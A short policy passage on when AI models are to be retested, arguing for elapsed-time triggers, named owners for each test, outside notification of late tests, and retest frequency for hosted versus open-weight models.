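Elapsed time is the easiest retesting trigger to write into a rule, because nobody has to notice a change for it to apply. It also catches gradual changes, such as falling computing costs, that no single event would reveal. The missed export checks suggest that the schedule should name the person responsible for each test, and that the developer should have to tell an outside body when a test is late. Otherwise a retest can be overdue for years without anyone in charge knowing.

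How often to retest depends on what the developer can still do with the result. For a hosted model, a test every few months is useful for as long as customers have access. Once attackers can download a stronger model than a given open-weight one, the money would be better spent testing the stronger model.
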